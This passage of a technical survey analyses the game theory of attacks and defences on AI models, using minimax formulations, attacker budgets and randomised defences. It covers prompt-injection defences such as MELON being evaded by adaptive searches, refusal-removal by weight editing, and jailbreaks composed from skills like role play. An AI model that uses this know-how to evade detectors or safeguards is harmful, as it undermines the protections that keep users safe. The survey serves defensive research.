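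Limits on text attacks tend to specify where the attacker can write. In *PIPETTE*, the attacker can add text to the emails, web pages and other data that the agent retrieves, but cannot change the system prompt, the user's request, the agent's past actions, the model's weights or the software around it. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the whole prompt. If the model's weights are public, the attacker can also change the model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) studies attackers who download a model and remove its tendency to refuse, either by editing its weights or by altering its internal signals as it runs.

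### Knowledge of the defence

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Security researchers still follow this principle. Muhamed and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker knows which defence the developer applied and can adapt to it.

The minimax formula builds in this assumption, since it evaluates each defence against its worst-case attacker, even if a real attacker would not know enough to choose that attack. Suppose a defence depends on a secret four-digit code. If the code is a fixed part of *d*, the class contains an attacker whose first guess is right, and the supremum of the ASR is 100 per cent. To represent the code as secret, the defender has to treat it as drawn at random after the attacker has settled on a method, and average the ASR over the draws. A single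 guess then succeeds 0.01 per cent of the time.

The design of a defence is much harder to keep secret than a key, because papers, code and former employees can all reveal it. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, shows how useful such knowledge can be to an attacker. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral request to summarise the tools' output. If any tool call appears in both runs, MELON flags an injection, because the instruction for that call probably came from the data and not from the user.

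An automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time without explicit knowledge of the defence, on an agent that used Llama-3.3-70B. By chance, it found injections that triggered the malicious call in the normal run but not in MELON's second run. When the researchers simulated an attacker with perfect knowledge of MELON's paper and code, the search quickly learned to write such injections, and success rose to 95 per cent.

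Secrecy would therefore have helped this defender a little, since it kept the search's result 19 points lower, but would not have made the agent safe. The comparison covers one defence, one model and one search method, so the gap may differ elsewhere.

### Access, feedback and budget

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can observe its internal states and compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. At the middle level, the attacker can only query the model but sees the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text.

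More access can only help an attacker in principle, but researchers may not know how to use it. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods still unreliable against language models, because text consists of separate symbols and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. *PIPETTE* tests only attacks that need no gradients, since an agent's tool calls interrupt the gradient calculation. That is a practical reason to leave out gradient attacks, but a skilled attacker with the model's weights might still succeed with them.

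The feedback an attacker receives is a separate choice from the access it has. *PIPETTE* lets the attacker query the deployed agent repeatedly and see the full record of each attempt. Someone who plants an injection on a web page will often see much less, perhaps only whether a stolen document arrives. *PIPETTE*'s assumption therefore favours the attacker, which is the safer error for a defender to make. Nasr and colleagues likewise gave their search the confidence scores of the detectors it was trying to evade, which a commercial product does not have to reveal.

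An attacker's budget can be measured in queries, tokens (the word pieces that a model reads and writes), computing power or time, and these are not interchangeable. One well-known gradient attack, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Through an interface that allows 1,000 requests a day, that would take more than eight months. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can run the model privately, so the rate limit doesn't apply and only computing power matters.

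Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computing it takes to break. They argue that a defence that falls to a cluster of ordinary processors running for 24 hours lacks the kind of security that encryption offers. This is a sensible standard for a claim that a defence is robust. A company may still have good reason to care how much computing an attack takes, because many attackers will give up long before using a day of cluster time.

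### The attacker as a policy

A single input cannot represent an attacker who reacts to what the system does. The usual solution is to treat the attacker as a policy, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far:

$$a_t = \alpha(h_{t-1}), \qquad h_{t-1} = (a_1, z_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, z_{t-1}).$$

Here $a_t$ is the attacker's action at turn *t*, such as a prompt or an edit to a document, and $z_t$ is what the attacker observes afterwards. The policy α may be randomized. The class $\Pi_B$ contains every policy whose total cost stays within a budget *B*, and the supremum is now over these policies.

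$\mathrm{ASR}(d, \alpha)$ then becomes the probability that the attacker reaches the goal before the budget runs out. Even a policy that only repeats the same attempt can achieve a high ASR. If an injection works 1 time in 50 and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 87 per cent.

Policies also make precise the two meanings of "adaptive" that *PIPETTE* separates. A defence-adaptive attacker picks α to suit the defence, while an iterative-adaptive attacker uses an α whose actions depend on the history. An attacker can have both properties, only one, or neither.

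| | Does not react to responses | Revises the attack after each response |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the defence | Static attacker | Iterative-adaptive only, like the search that reached 76 per cent against MELON |
| Designs the attack for the defence | Defence-adaptive only, such as one tailored injection sent once | Both, like the search that reached 95 per cent |

*PIPETTE* assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but it classifies its test attacks as static or iterative-adaptive, which differ only in their use of feedback. Neither definition requires the attack to exploit that knowledge. Readers of such papers should check whether the tested attacks use all the powers that the threat model allows.

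### A formula that counts what the attacker learns

Dutta and colleagues' formula, which reduces to the constrained minimax problem when its two penalties are zero, puts these pieces together:

$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sup_{\alpha \in \Pi_B} \Big[ P(V{=}1 \mid d, \alpha) + \lambda_1 \, I(\Xi; Z_{1:T} \mid d_{\text{pub}}, \alpha) + \lambda_2 \, \text{cost}(d) \Big]$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{utility} \mid d, \text{benign}] \ge \tau .$$

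- $\Pi_B$ is the set of attacker policies that stay within a budget of *B* tokens.
- $V$ equals 1 if at least one undesired outcome occurs during the session, so the first term is the ASR by session.
- $\Xi$ stands for hidden facts that would help the attacker, such as which filter fails under pressure.
- $Z_{1:T}$ is everything the attacker observes over *T* turns, including refusals, error messages and response times.
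- $d_{\text{pub}}$ is the part of the defence that the attacker can see from the start.
- $I$ is mutual information, the expected reduction in the attacker's uncertainty about Ξ.
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of the two penalties.
- $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable performance in benign sessions.

If exactly one of a system's eight filters is weak, and each is equally likely to be the weak one, the attacker starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. A response that is only "refused" or "answered" gives at most 1 bit, so the attacker needs at least three exchanges to be sure of identifying the weak filter. An error message that names the weak filter could give all 3 bits in one exchange.

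Dutta and colleagues also describe one attacker in the class, which assigns a probability to each possible value of Ξ and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every response. It then takes the action that maximizes the immediate chance of success plus λ times the expected information. Because this attacker plans only one step ahead, a policy that plans further may do better. Dutta and colleagues make the same point about their question-asking experiments, where the most informative next question is not always part of the best overall strategy. The attacker's success rate is therefore only a lower bound on the supremum.

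The information term can change which attacker counts as the worst. Suppose $\lambda_1$ is 0.1 per bit. An attacker who succeeds 30 per cent of the time and learns 1 bit scores 0.4, while one who succeeds 10 per cent of the time and learns 4 bits scores 0.5. The defender then prepares for the less successful attacker. The information term also partly counts the same harm twice, because anything the attacker learns and uses in the same session already raises the first term. The penalty makes more sense if attackers keep what they learn for later sessions or share it with others.

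Kerckhoffs's principle raises a further problem because an attacker who already knows Ξ has nothing left to learn. The information term is therefore zero for that attacker and matters only for attackers who start with less than full knowledge.

The term suggests some practical measures. If every refusal has the same wording, length and delay, the attacker learns only that the system refused. But honest users also don't learn how to reword a harmless request, which can increase benign loss. Dutta and colleagues also suggest capping the information that leaks per thousand tokens. A cap of 0.5 bits with a budget of 20,000 tokens allows at most 10 bits to leak, which is enough to identify one possibility among 1,024.

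The formula has not been tested experimentally. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that Ξ is a modelling choice, not something a defender can observe directly.

### Why enlarging the class can only raise the worst case

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be contained in a larger class $\mathcal{A}'$, and fix a defence *d*. Every attacker in $\mathcal{A}$ is also in $\mathcal{A}'$, so none of them exceeds $\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}'} \mathrm{ASR}(d,a)$; and since $\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(d,a)$ is the least number that none of them exceeds,

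$$\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \mathrm{ASR}(d,a) \;\le\; \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}'} \mathrm{ASR}(d,a).$$

A larger budget adds policies to $\Pi_B$ without removing any, so the worst case for a given defence never falls as the budget grows. This holds for every defence, so it also holds for the best feasible one. A defender who cannot settle on one budget can therefore plot the worst case against the budget and see where it becomes unacceptable.

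If the class is too small, the result is true but useless. Suppose it contains only 1,000 published jailbreak prompts. A filter that blocks exactly those strings has a worst-case attack success rate of zero and almost no benign loss, so it solves the problem, but an attacker can get past it by changing one word of a prompt.

A milder version of this mistake is to define the class as a list of methods. Muhamed and colleagues take their worst case over a family of attacks, such as a particular tool with a set number of trials. The maximum over such a list can be computed, but the class excludes an attacker who invents a new method with the same access and budget. Defining the class by the attacker's powers includes that attacker, but then nobody can compute the supremum by going through a list.

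If the class is too large, no useful defence can do well. An attacker who may change every pixel without limit can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label can withstand the attack. In the invented example with four defences, suppose the class gains an attacker who always succeeds unless the system refuses everything. With ε = 5, the filter, the hardened model and the undefended system all have a worst case of 100, so they tie under the formula. A defender who wants a lower worst case has to refuse everything.

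Someone who has a model's weights and unlimited resources can retrain it to do almost anything, so Muhamed and colleagues exclude attackers who fine-tune the model with gradients and attackers who have a copy from before the defence. They justify this by saying that most tampering with public models uses simple ready-made tools. These exclusions are reasonable for a company that adds the defence before it releases a new model. They do not fit the main model in the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because its undefended version is already public and an attacker can use that instead.

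### Attackers with needs and costs of their own

Someone who removes a model's refusals usually wants a model that still works. Some attacks make the model comply with harmful requests but also ruin its answers, and counting them as full successes would overstate the danger. Muhamed and colleagues therefore define a capability-constrained attack success rate:

$$\text{CC-ASR}_{\tau}(d) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}:\; U(d,a) \ge \tau} \mathrm{ASR}(d,a),$$

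where $U(d,a)$ is the usefulness of the model after the attack and τ is the lowest usefulness that the attacker will accept. Suppose one attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time but leaves the model with a usefulness score of 3 out of 10, while another succeeds 60 per cent of the time and leaves it at 7. With τ = 6, only the second attack counts and the rate is 60 per cent. The condition removes attackers from the class, so by the argument above this rate can never exceed the ordinary worst case.

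This τ is different from the one in the active-inference formula. Dutta and colleagues' threshold limits which defences are feasible in order to protect honest users of the defended system, while Muhamed and colleagues' threshold limits which attacks count, based on what the attacker needs. A defender has to choose the attacker's threshold cautiously. If *U* measures general conversation, an attack that ruins the model's small talk but leaves its knowledge of weapons intact could fall below the threshold, and the defender would ignore it even though it is dangerous.

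Attackers may also care about cost. Kouam, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*, model an organisation that chooses among cryptographic algorithms and an attacker who chooses among ways to break them. The attacker maximises the value of a successful attack, times its probability, minus the cost. In one example with made-up figures, success is worth 1,200, the budget is 500, and the attacker can combine any of these methods:

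| Method | Chance of success (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 35 | 200 |
| 3 | 42 | 280 |
| 4 | 25 | 120 |

The most profitable combination is methods 1, 2 and 4, which costs 420 and succeeds 61 per cent of the time. Kouam and colleagues call this the "true worst-case risk", but it is the worst case only for attackers who weigh cost against success. Methods 1, 3 and 4 together cost 500, the whole budget, and succeed 65.2 per cent of the time, which is the supremum over all attackers with that budget. A state that wants the message whatever the cost within that budget would choose this combination.

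### When the budget is unknown

A defender rarely knows an attacker's budget. One option is to list the possible budgets and prepare for the one that is worst for the defender. This is the largest budget on the list, because a larger budget can never hurt the attacker in the minimax problem.

Kouam and colleagues compare this with minimax regret. The regret of a strategy *p* at budget *k* is

$$R(p,k) = V^*(k) - V(p,k),$$

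where $V(p,k)$ is the defender's gain from the strategy and $V^*(k)$ is the best gain possible for a defender who knew the budget in advance. The defender then chooses the strategy whose largest regret over all the budgets is smallest.

In one example, the defender divides use among eight algorithms. The defender's gain is the value of what stays protected, minus running costs, plus a small bonus for resistance to quantum computers. The attacker's possible budgets are 11, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The defender's gain from each algorithm never rises as the attacker's budget increases, so the defender's worst-case strategy is the one designed for a budget of 30.

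| Attacker's actual budget | Best possible gain | Gain of the worst-case strategy | Gain of the minimax-regret strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 70.2 | 43.9 | 66.9 |
| 15 | 54.1 | 43.9 | 50.8 |
| 20 | 54.0 | 43.9 | 50.8 |
| 25 or 30 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 15.8 |

The worst-case strategy's regret reaches 26.3 when the attacker is weak, while the minimax-regret strategy's regret never exceeds 3.3. The minimax-regret strategy relies more on algorithms that a weak attacker cannot break but a strong one almost always can.

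The result looks less one-sided when measured by attack success. With the paper's success probabilities, switching from the worst-case strategy to the minimax-regret one cuts the weakest attacker's chance of success from 44.0 to 22.6 per cent and raises the strongest attacker's from 63.8 to 67.5 per cent. The constrained minimax objective depends only on the strongest attacker, so the switch is a mistake by that standard, but a defender who expects many weak attackers may well accept the 3.7-point increase. Minimax regret also depends on every budget in the list, so adding an implausibly small one can change which strategy is chosen.

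These figures illustrate the decision rule and are not advice on encryption. Kouam and colleagues approximated many of the inputs. They measured the difficulty of an attack by the logarithm of the computing it needs, then added the logarithms for separate attacks, which greatly overstates the computing needed to combine them. Both strategies also assign 40 per cent of use to SHA-256, a hash function, which cannot encrypt a message that someone else has to read.

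### A set of attackers or a distribution over them

Neither rule for unknown budgets uses probabilities. A defender who has some idea of how common each kind of attacker is can instead minimise the average success rate,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P}\big[\mathrm{ASR}(d,a)\big],$$

where *P* is a probability distribution over attackers. The D-SEC measure of Pfister and colleagues does this when it averages over the people who happened to play their game.

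In the invented example, the static, query-based and fully informed attackers succeed 2, 70 and 90 per cent of the time against the filter, and 5, 30 and 60 per cent against the hardened model. If 98 per cent of attackers are static and 1 per cent belong to each of the other types, the filter is better, with an average attack success rate of 3.6 per cent compared with 5.8 for the hardened model. If the shares are 90, 5 and 5 per cent, the hardened model is better, with an average of 9.0 per cent compared with 9.8 for the filter. The worst-case rate is 60 per cent for the hardened model and 90 for the filter, whatever the shares are.

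The average is the right quantity for estimating how many attacks will succeed next month, if the shares are correct. The shares are hard to estimate because attackers respond to the defence. When a filter stops a static attack, some attackers give up and others switch to a method that works. Shares measured before the filter was in place will then make the filter look safer than it is. A single success can also be enough for many attackers, because whoever finds the method can publish it and turn a rare attack into a common one.

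A defender who can only give a range for the shares can use the highest average success rate within that range. The wider the range, the closer this comes to the minimax problem. If any shares are possible, the highest average equals the supremum, because the distribution can place all its weight on an attacker whose success rate is as close to the supremum as desired.

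## Does it matter who moves first, and does randomising help?

In the constrained minimax problem, the defender moves first and the attacker responds. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender could choose the best defence against that attack. This reverses the order of the minimum and the maximum, which can greatly change the answer.

### Min-max and max-min

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Half the points lie at 0 on a line and have the label −1. The rest lie at −1 and +1 in equal numbers and have the label +1. The attacker may move each point by at most 1. The defender has two classifiers. The first gives the label +1 to everything left of −½, and the second gives it to everything right of +½.

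The attacker can move all the outer points to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. That leaves the middle points, which fool the first classifier if they move left and the second if they move right.

| Error rate (%) | Middle points move left | Middle points move right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Second classifier | 50 | 100 | 100 |

If the defender chooses first, the error rate is 100 per cent. If the attacker chooses first, the defender picks the other classifier and the error rate is 50 per cent. In general,

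$$\sup_a \min_d \mathrm{ASR}(d,a) \;\le\; \min_d \sup_a \mathrm{ASR}(d,a).$$

To see why, take any defence $d_0$ and any attacker $a_0$. The best defence against $a_0$ allows at most the success rate that $a_0$ achieves against $d_0$, and the best attack on $d_0$ achieves at least that rate. The left-hand quantity for $a_0$ is therefore at most the right-hand quantity for $d_0$. This holds for every pair, including the attacker with the largest left-hand value and the defence with the smallest right-hand value.

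Both orders of play give the same value if one attacker is best against every defence. This holds in the invented table of four defences, where no attacker does better than the fully informed one in any row, so both orders give 60 at ε = 5.

In 1928, von Neumann proved that the two sides are also equal in any finite table if both players may choose at random and the payoff is the average. In the example, a defender who uses each classifier half the time has an error rate of 75 per cent whichever way the points move. An attacker who flips a coin for each middle point causes the same error rate against either classifier. Neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, so this pair of strategies is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

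Maurice Sion extended the result to infinite sets of choices in 1958. His theorem requires three things:

- Both sets of choices are convex, meaning that a weighted average of two choices is also a choice, and at least one set is compact (for ordinary vectors, closed and bounded).
- For a fixed attack, an average of two defences never allows more success than the worse of the two, and the success rate has no upward jumps at limit points as the defence varies.
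- For a fixed defence, an average of two attacks never does worse than the weaker of the two, and the success rate has no downward jumps at limit points as the attack varies.

Neural networks usually fail the second condition, because averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. Probability distributions over networks avoid this problem, because an attack's success rate against a randomly drawn network is the weighted average of its success rates against each network. Adding a limit on average benign loss doesn't bring the problem back, because mixing two distributions that meet the limit produces another that meets it.

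### Publishing a defence puts the attacker second

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other responds. A developer who publishes a defence, or deploys it where attackers can study it, is the leader. Min-max, in which the defender moves first, is usually the right order for a security claim because attackers tend to learn the design.

The attacker must sometimes move first, as when planting an injection on a web page without knowing which agents will read it. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) links this case to transferable attacks, which are meant to work on many classifiers. In the paper's game, the inequality between max-min and min-max is strict, so an attack built for an unknown classifier is never as good as one tailored to a known classifier. A defender who tests only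 with transferred attacks therefore measures something closer to max-min, which is too optimistic if the real attacker can study the system.

Von Neumann's theorem implies that a defender who randomises can publish the probabilities without weakening the defence, as long as the outcome of each draw stays hidden until the attacker has acted.

### Randomising under a loss limit

At ε = 2, the best single defence in the four-defence table is the filter, with a worst case of 90. Suppose the defender instead uses the hardened model in a random two-thirds of sessions and no defence in the others. The average benign loss is ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 0 = 2, which meets the limit. The worst case is ⅔ × 60 + ⅓ × 95 = 71.7. This equals the optimal value of the Lagrangian dual found earlier, so randomising closes the duality gap of 18.3 points.

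The defender gains here because the limit applies to an average, so the mixture can include a model that exceeds the limit by itself. If a contract caps the loss in every session, the defender can't use this mixture. In the classifier example, the defender gained because the attacker had to guess which of two attacks would work, but here the fully informed attacker is the strongest in both kinds of session and has nothing to guess.

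An attacker who sees the draw but must attack immediately still succeeds 71.7 per cent of the time. One who can also wait for an undefended session succeeds 95 per cent of the time, so against this attacker the mixture is worse than the filter. Seeing the draw may be easy, since a hardened model often words its answers differently. An attacker who cannot see it can try again. With a fresh draw each time, the chance of meeting an undefended session is 70 per cent in three attempts and 98 per cent in ten. Drawing once per user would stop this, but a third of users would then have no protection.

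In the classifier example, the attacker only needs to see which classifier was drawn to undo the benefit of randomising. The attacker moves the middle points left against the first classifier and right against the second, and the error rate returns to 100 per cent.

For a finite list of attacks and defences, a linear program finds the best mixture:

$$\min_{p,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_d p_d\,\mathrm{ASR}(d,a) \le v \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \sum_d p_d\,\mathrm{loss}(d) \le \varepsilon,$$

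where the $p_d$ are probabilities that sum to 1. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses this approach, without the loss limit, on a table of published attacks and defences. The solution takes polynomial time, but its guarantee covers only the attacks in the table.

A defender facing attackers who weigh costs may not need the lowest possible *v*. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) finds that, under certain conditions, there is a single equilibrium in which both sides randomise, and the defender's mixture holds the ASR at the threshold where attacking is no better than not attacking. If that threshold were 80 per cent in the four-defence table, the defender could reach it by using the hardened model in 43 per cent of sessions, with a benign loss of only 1.3. But an attacker willing to accept a lower success rate would still attack.

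### What the theory proves for image classifiers

Pinot and colleagues study classifiers with two possible labels and an attacker who can move each input a limited distance. The attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each input moved or for the distance moved. They prove that this game has no equilibrium without randomisation, because once the defender adapts to an attack, a different attack becomes the best one. Without the penalty, the attacker may shift every point towards the decision boundary, which can produce a trivial equilibrium.

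They also prove that for any single classifier there is a random mixture with a strictly lower worst case. The mixture combines the original classifier with the best response to its strongest attack, and gives the original most of the weight. The attacker in this theorem does not randomise or see which classifier is drawn. The theorem sets no minimum size for the improvement, so it could be very small.

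Their practical version trains one network against attacks, then trains a second in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first. It uses the second for a random 20 per cent of inputs. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to the mixture was 55 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for a single adversarially trained network. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83 to 80 per cent, so a defender who could accept a drop of at most 2 points could not have used it.

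Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) show in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the attack in this test was too weak. Adapted PGD follows the gradient of the average loss over both networks. For linear classifiers, they prove that this amounts to attacking a blend of the two, which may not resemble either. Suppose the attacker can move an input by up to 1 unit, and moving it 0.8 units east fools one classifier while moving it 0.8 units north fools the other. Moving straight east or north succeeds half the time. Following the average gradient moves the input north-east, which covers only 0.71 units in each direction and fools neither classifier.

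Their own attack goes through the classifiers one at a time, computes a change that would fool each one, and keeps the change if the average accuracy does not rise. On CIFAR-10, with five network designs, the attack lowered the mixture's accuracy below that of a single adversarially trained network.

A rough calculation also suggests that 55 per cent was too high. Suppose the attacker can always fool the second network, which had no adversarial training, and the first resists on 42 per cent of images. The attacker targets the second network on those images, leaving 80 per cent accuracy, and the first network on the rest, leaving at most 20 per cent, so overall accuracy is at most 45 per cent. These points remove the main experimental evidence that this way of randomising helps, but they don't refute the theorem, which assumes an exact best response that ordinary training may not find.

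Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides randomise. Meunier and colleagues proved that min-max and max-min are equal when they do. Their attacker can move each input up to a fixed distance without a penalty. Their proof requires a bounded loss that satisfies a mild continuity condition. The ordinary count of errors meets this condition for networks with continuous activation functions.

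The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the defender may not, so in general the theorem guarantees only strategies as close to equilibrium as desired. With a finite set of classifiers, an exact equilibrium exists, but it can be difficult to compute because the inner problem is usually NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, mixtures of two or more networks beat a single adversarially trained one by a little over 1 percentage point but took roughly four to twelve times as long to train. They caution that the experiments took too much computation to allow precise conclusions. The final test also used gradient attacks adapted to mixtures, so Dbouk and Shanbhag's criticism may apply here too.

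A defender can sometimes get the benefit of randomising without keeping anything secret. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) draws the random numbers in advance, fixes them, and takes a majority vote over the resulting classifiers. If no attack on an input fools more than 30 per cent of the possible draws, a vote over enough fixed draws resists every attack with high probability. With a million possible attacks on the input, about 230 draws give 99 per cent confidence. But an attack that fools 60 per cent of the possible draws will almost certainly fool a vote over enough of them, and will then succeed every time. Voting therefore doesn't help with the middle points in Meunier and colleagues' example, where each attack fools exactly half the mixture.

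### One attack for all inputs, or the best attack for each

Meunier and colleagues measure the risk of a random classifier as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \sup_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta} \big[ \ell(\theta, x', y) \big] \Big],$$

where *x′* is the altered input, θ the classifier drawn and ℓ the loss. The supremum lies inside the average over inputs but outside the average over draws, so the attacker sees the input and not the draw. Moving a supremum inside an average can only raise the result, because the attacker can then adapt to whatever the average covers.

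The same applies to inputs. Take two inputs and two attacks, each of which works on one input only. Whichever attack the attacker fixes for both inputs, it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Choosing the right attack for each input succeeds 100 per cent of the time:

$$\sup_a \mathbb{E}_x[\text{success}(a,x)] = 50\%, \qquad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sup_a \text{success}(a,x)\big] = 100\%.$$

The difference disappears if the attacker class includes a policy that looks at the input and then picks an attack. A jailbreak user can follow such a policy, since they write the whole prompt. Someone who plants the same text on a thousand web pages often cannot, so the lower number may describe them better. A tester who runs many attacks and counts an input as broken if any works reports the higher number, which assumes the attacker knows the right attack for each input or can try them all.

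Maloyan's (2026) thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines two measures of vulnerability that differ in this way. The global index *V* averages over inputs and over attacks drawn from a chosen distribution. The local measure takes the worst small change to each input and then averages over inputs. The next table applies both measures to the example, assuming that every attack is an allowed small change and all attacks are equally likely. It then adds a third attack that never works.

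| Measure | Two attacks (%) | With a useless third attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Global index *V* | 50 | 33 |
| Best fixed attack | 50 | 50 |
| Local measure | 100 | 100 |

Adding a useless attack lowers *V*, so the system looks safer although the attacker has lost nothing. A supremum never falls when the attacker class grows. Maloyan notes that the two measures agree if the set contains only one attack and that attack searches for the worst change to every input. Anyone reporting *V* needs to state how they weighted the attacks.

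Maloyan also proves that *V* cannot exceed the share of inputs on which some small change alters the system's decision, if the system behaves correctly without an attack. The proof uses the worst change to each input, so the same limit holds for the local measure when the system's decisions are deterministic. The limit does not apply to prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are not small changes.

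### A game with a limited defence budget

*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* applies the distinction between fixed and per-input attacks to jailbreaks. The attacker starts with a harmful intent and hides it using one or more skills, such as role play or metaphor. An attacker who picks the least-defended skill for each intent does at least as well as one who uses the same skill for every intent. The two do equally well only if the same skill is the least defended for every intent.

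The defender divides a budget *c* among all pairs of intent *i* and skill *s*. The chance of detecting a pair is

$$a_{i,s} = \min\Big\{1, \; \sum_t T_{t \to s}\, r_{i,t}\Big\},$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the effort spent on intent *i* with skill *t*, and $T_{t \to s}$ measures how much of that effort carries over to skill *s*. If nothing carries over between skills and the budget is no larger than the number of combinations *n*, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

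$$1 - \frac{c}{n} \max_i p(i),$$

where $p(i)$ is the probability of intent *i*. The defender spends everything on the most common intent and spreads it evenly over the skills, because the attacker would exploit any gap.

With ten equally likely intents, ten skills and a defender's budget of 5, the attacker succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If the attacker must combine two skills, the defender has 45 pairs to cover and the attacker's success rate rises to 98.9 per cent. In an experiment on GPT-3.5, with filters on prompts and responses, the share of attempts that passed the filters and helped the attacker rose from 20 per cent with two available skills to 45 per cent with ten, and to 50 per cent with pairs. These increases match the predicted direction but don't test the formula, because nobody measured the defender's budget.

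In this formula, every unit of budget gives the same reduction. The paper also claims diminishing returns in a more realistic version, where effort carries over between skills to a limited extent and attacks become less useful as the attacker combines more skills. The proof averages the best allocations for two budgets. The averaged allocation uses the average of the two budgets and protects at least as well as the average of the two results. So if a budget of 4 gives 30 points of protection and a budget of 8 gives 50, a budget of 6 gives at least 40.

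The argument depends little on the two assumptions named in the proposition. It requires detection to rise in proportion to effort until it reaches its cap, total cost to be a simple sum, and each pair of intent and skill to have a fixed weight. It shows only that returns never increase. They could still be constant, as they are in the simpler formula, so the claim that the gains are "sublinear" is too strong.

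The fixed weights are a gap in the proof, because a real attacker switches to whichever skill is detected least. This gap is easy to close by having the defender maximise the lowest detection rate for each intent. Every condition stays linear, so the same averaging argument works. The assumption that detection is proportional to budget is harder to defend. If a filter catches almost nothing until the developer has collected enough training examples, the first part of the budget adds little detection and the next part adds a lot. Returns then increase at first, so the proposition fails.

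When the defender's budget is small, the paper proposes misleading the attacker. The defender makes one skill look weak, for instance by accepting a harmful request and returning a useless answer, and concentrates its budget on that skill. In the numerical example, this lowers the attacker's success rate from 95 to 50 per cent, because a budget of 5 fully protects the decoy for five of the ten intents. The paper proves that this strategy is optimal if the attacker believes the false signal. An attacker who knows about the trick avoids the decoy and meets no defence on the other nine skills. The success rate is then 100 per cent, which is higher than if the defender had publicly spread the budget evenly.

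## How is the strongest attack searched for?

Researchers usually approach the inner problem by starting from an initial attack and improving it step by step. This works best on images, because a pixel's value can change by a tiny amount and the search can follow the gradient.

### Projected gradient search

The standard method for images is PGD, which repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}} \big( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \big).$$

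$x^t$ is the altered image after *t* steps, *y* is the correct label, *L* is the loss of the network with parameters θ, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so each colour value moves up or down by α. The projection Π then brings the total change back within the allowed set *S*. If a colour value starts at 100 and may change by at most 8, a step that would take it to 109 leaves it at 108.

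The search can get stuck at a local maximum, where no small change raises the loss although a larger one might. Researchers therefore restart it from random points in the allowed set and keep the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were almost the same. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they accepted that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

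A network's measured robustness depends on how extensively the attack searches. One robustly trained network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had an accuracy of 93.2 per cent against an attack that took 40 steps from a single start. With 100 steps and 20 restarts, the same network's accuracy fell to 89.3 per cent, so its error rate rose by more than half, from 6.8 to 10.7 per cent.

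### Danskin's theorem

To train a network against its worst attack, the developer needs the gradient of the worst-case loss

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

This seems to require working out how the worst attack itself changes with θ. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, makes that unnecessary. If the loss is smooth in θ, the allowed set is closed and bounded, and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

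$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

The developer can find the worst attack, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary training step against the gradient of the loss on the altered image. This lowers the worst-case loss if the step is small enough and the gradient is not zero.

Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that the gradient at any exact worst attack gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, even when several attacks tie for worst. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with such a tie, where a step in that direction raises the worst-case loss, however small the step is.

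A tie between two attacks is enough to cause this. Suppose a network has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and two attacks have losses 5 + 2*u* + *v* and 5 − 2*u* + *v*. At *u* = *v* = 0, both losses are 5. The gradient for the first attack is (2, 1), so a training step of size 0.1 moves *u* to −0.2 and *v* to −0.1. The first loss falls to 4.5, but the second rises to 5.3, which raises the worst-case loss. Lowering *v* alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 4.9. The corollary's proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but with a tie, moving the opposite way can raise it too.

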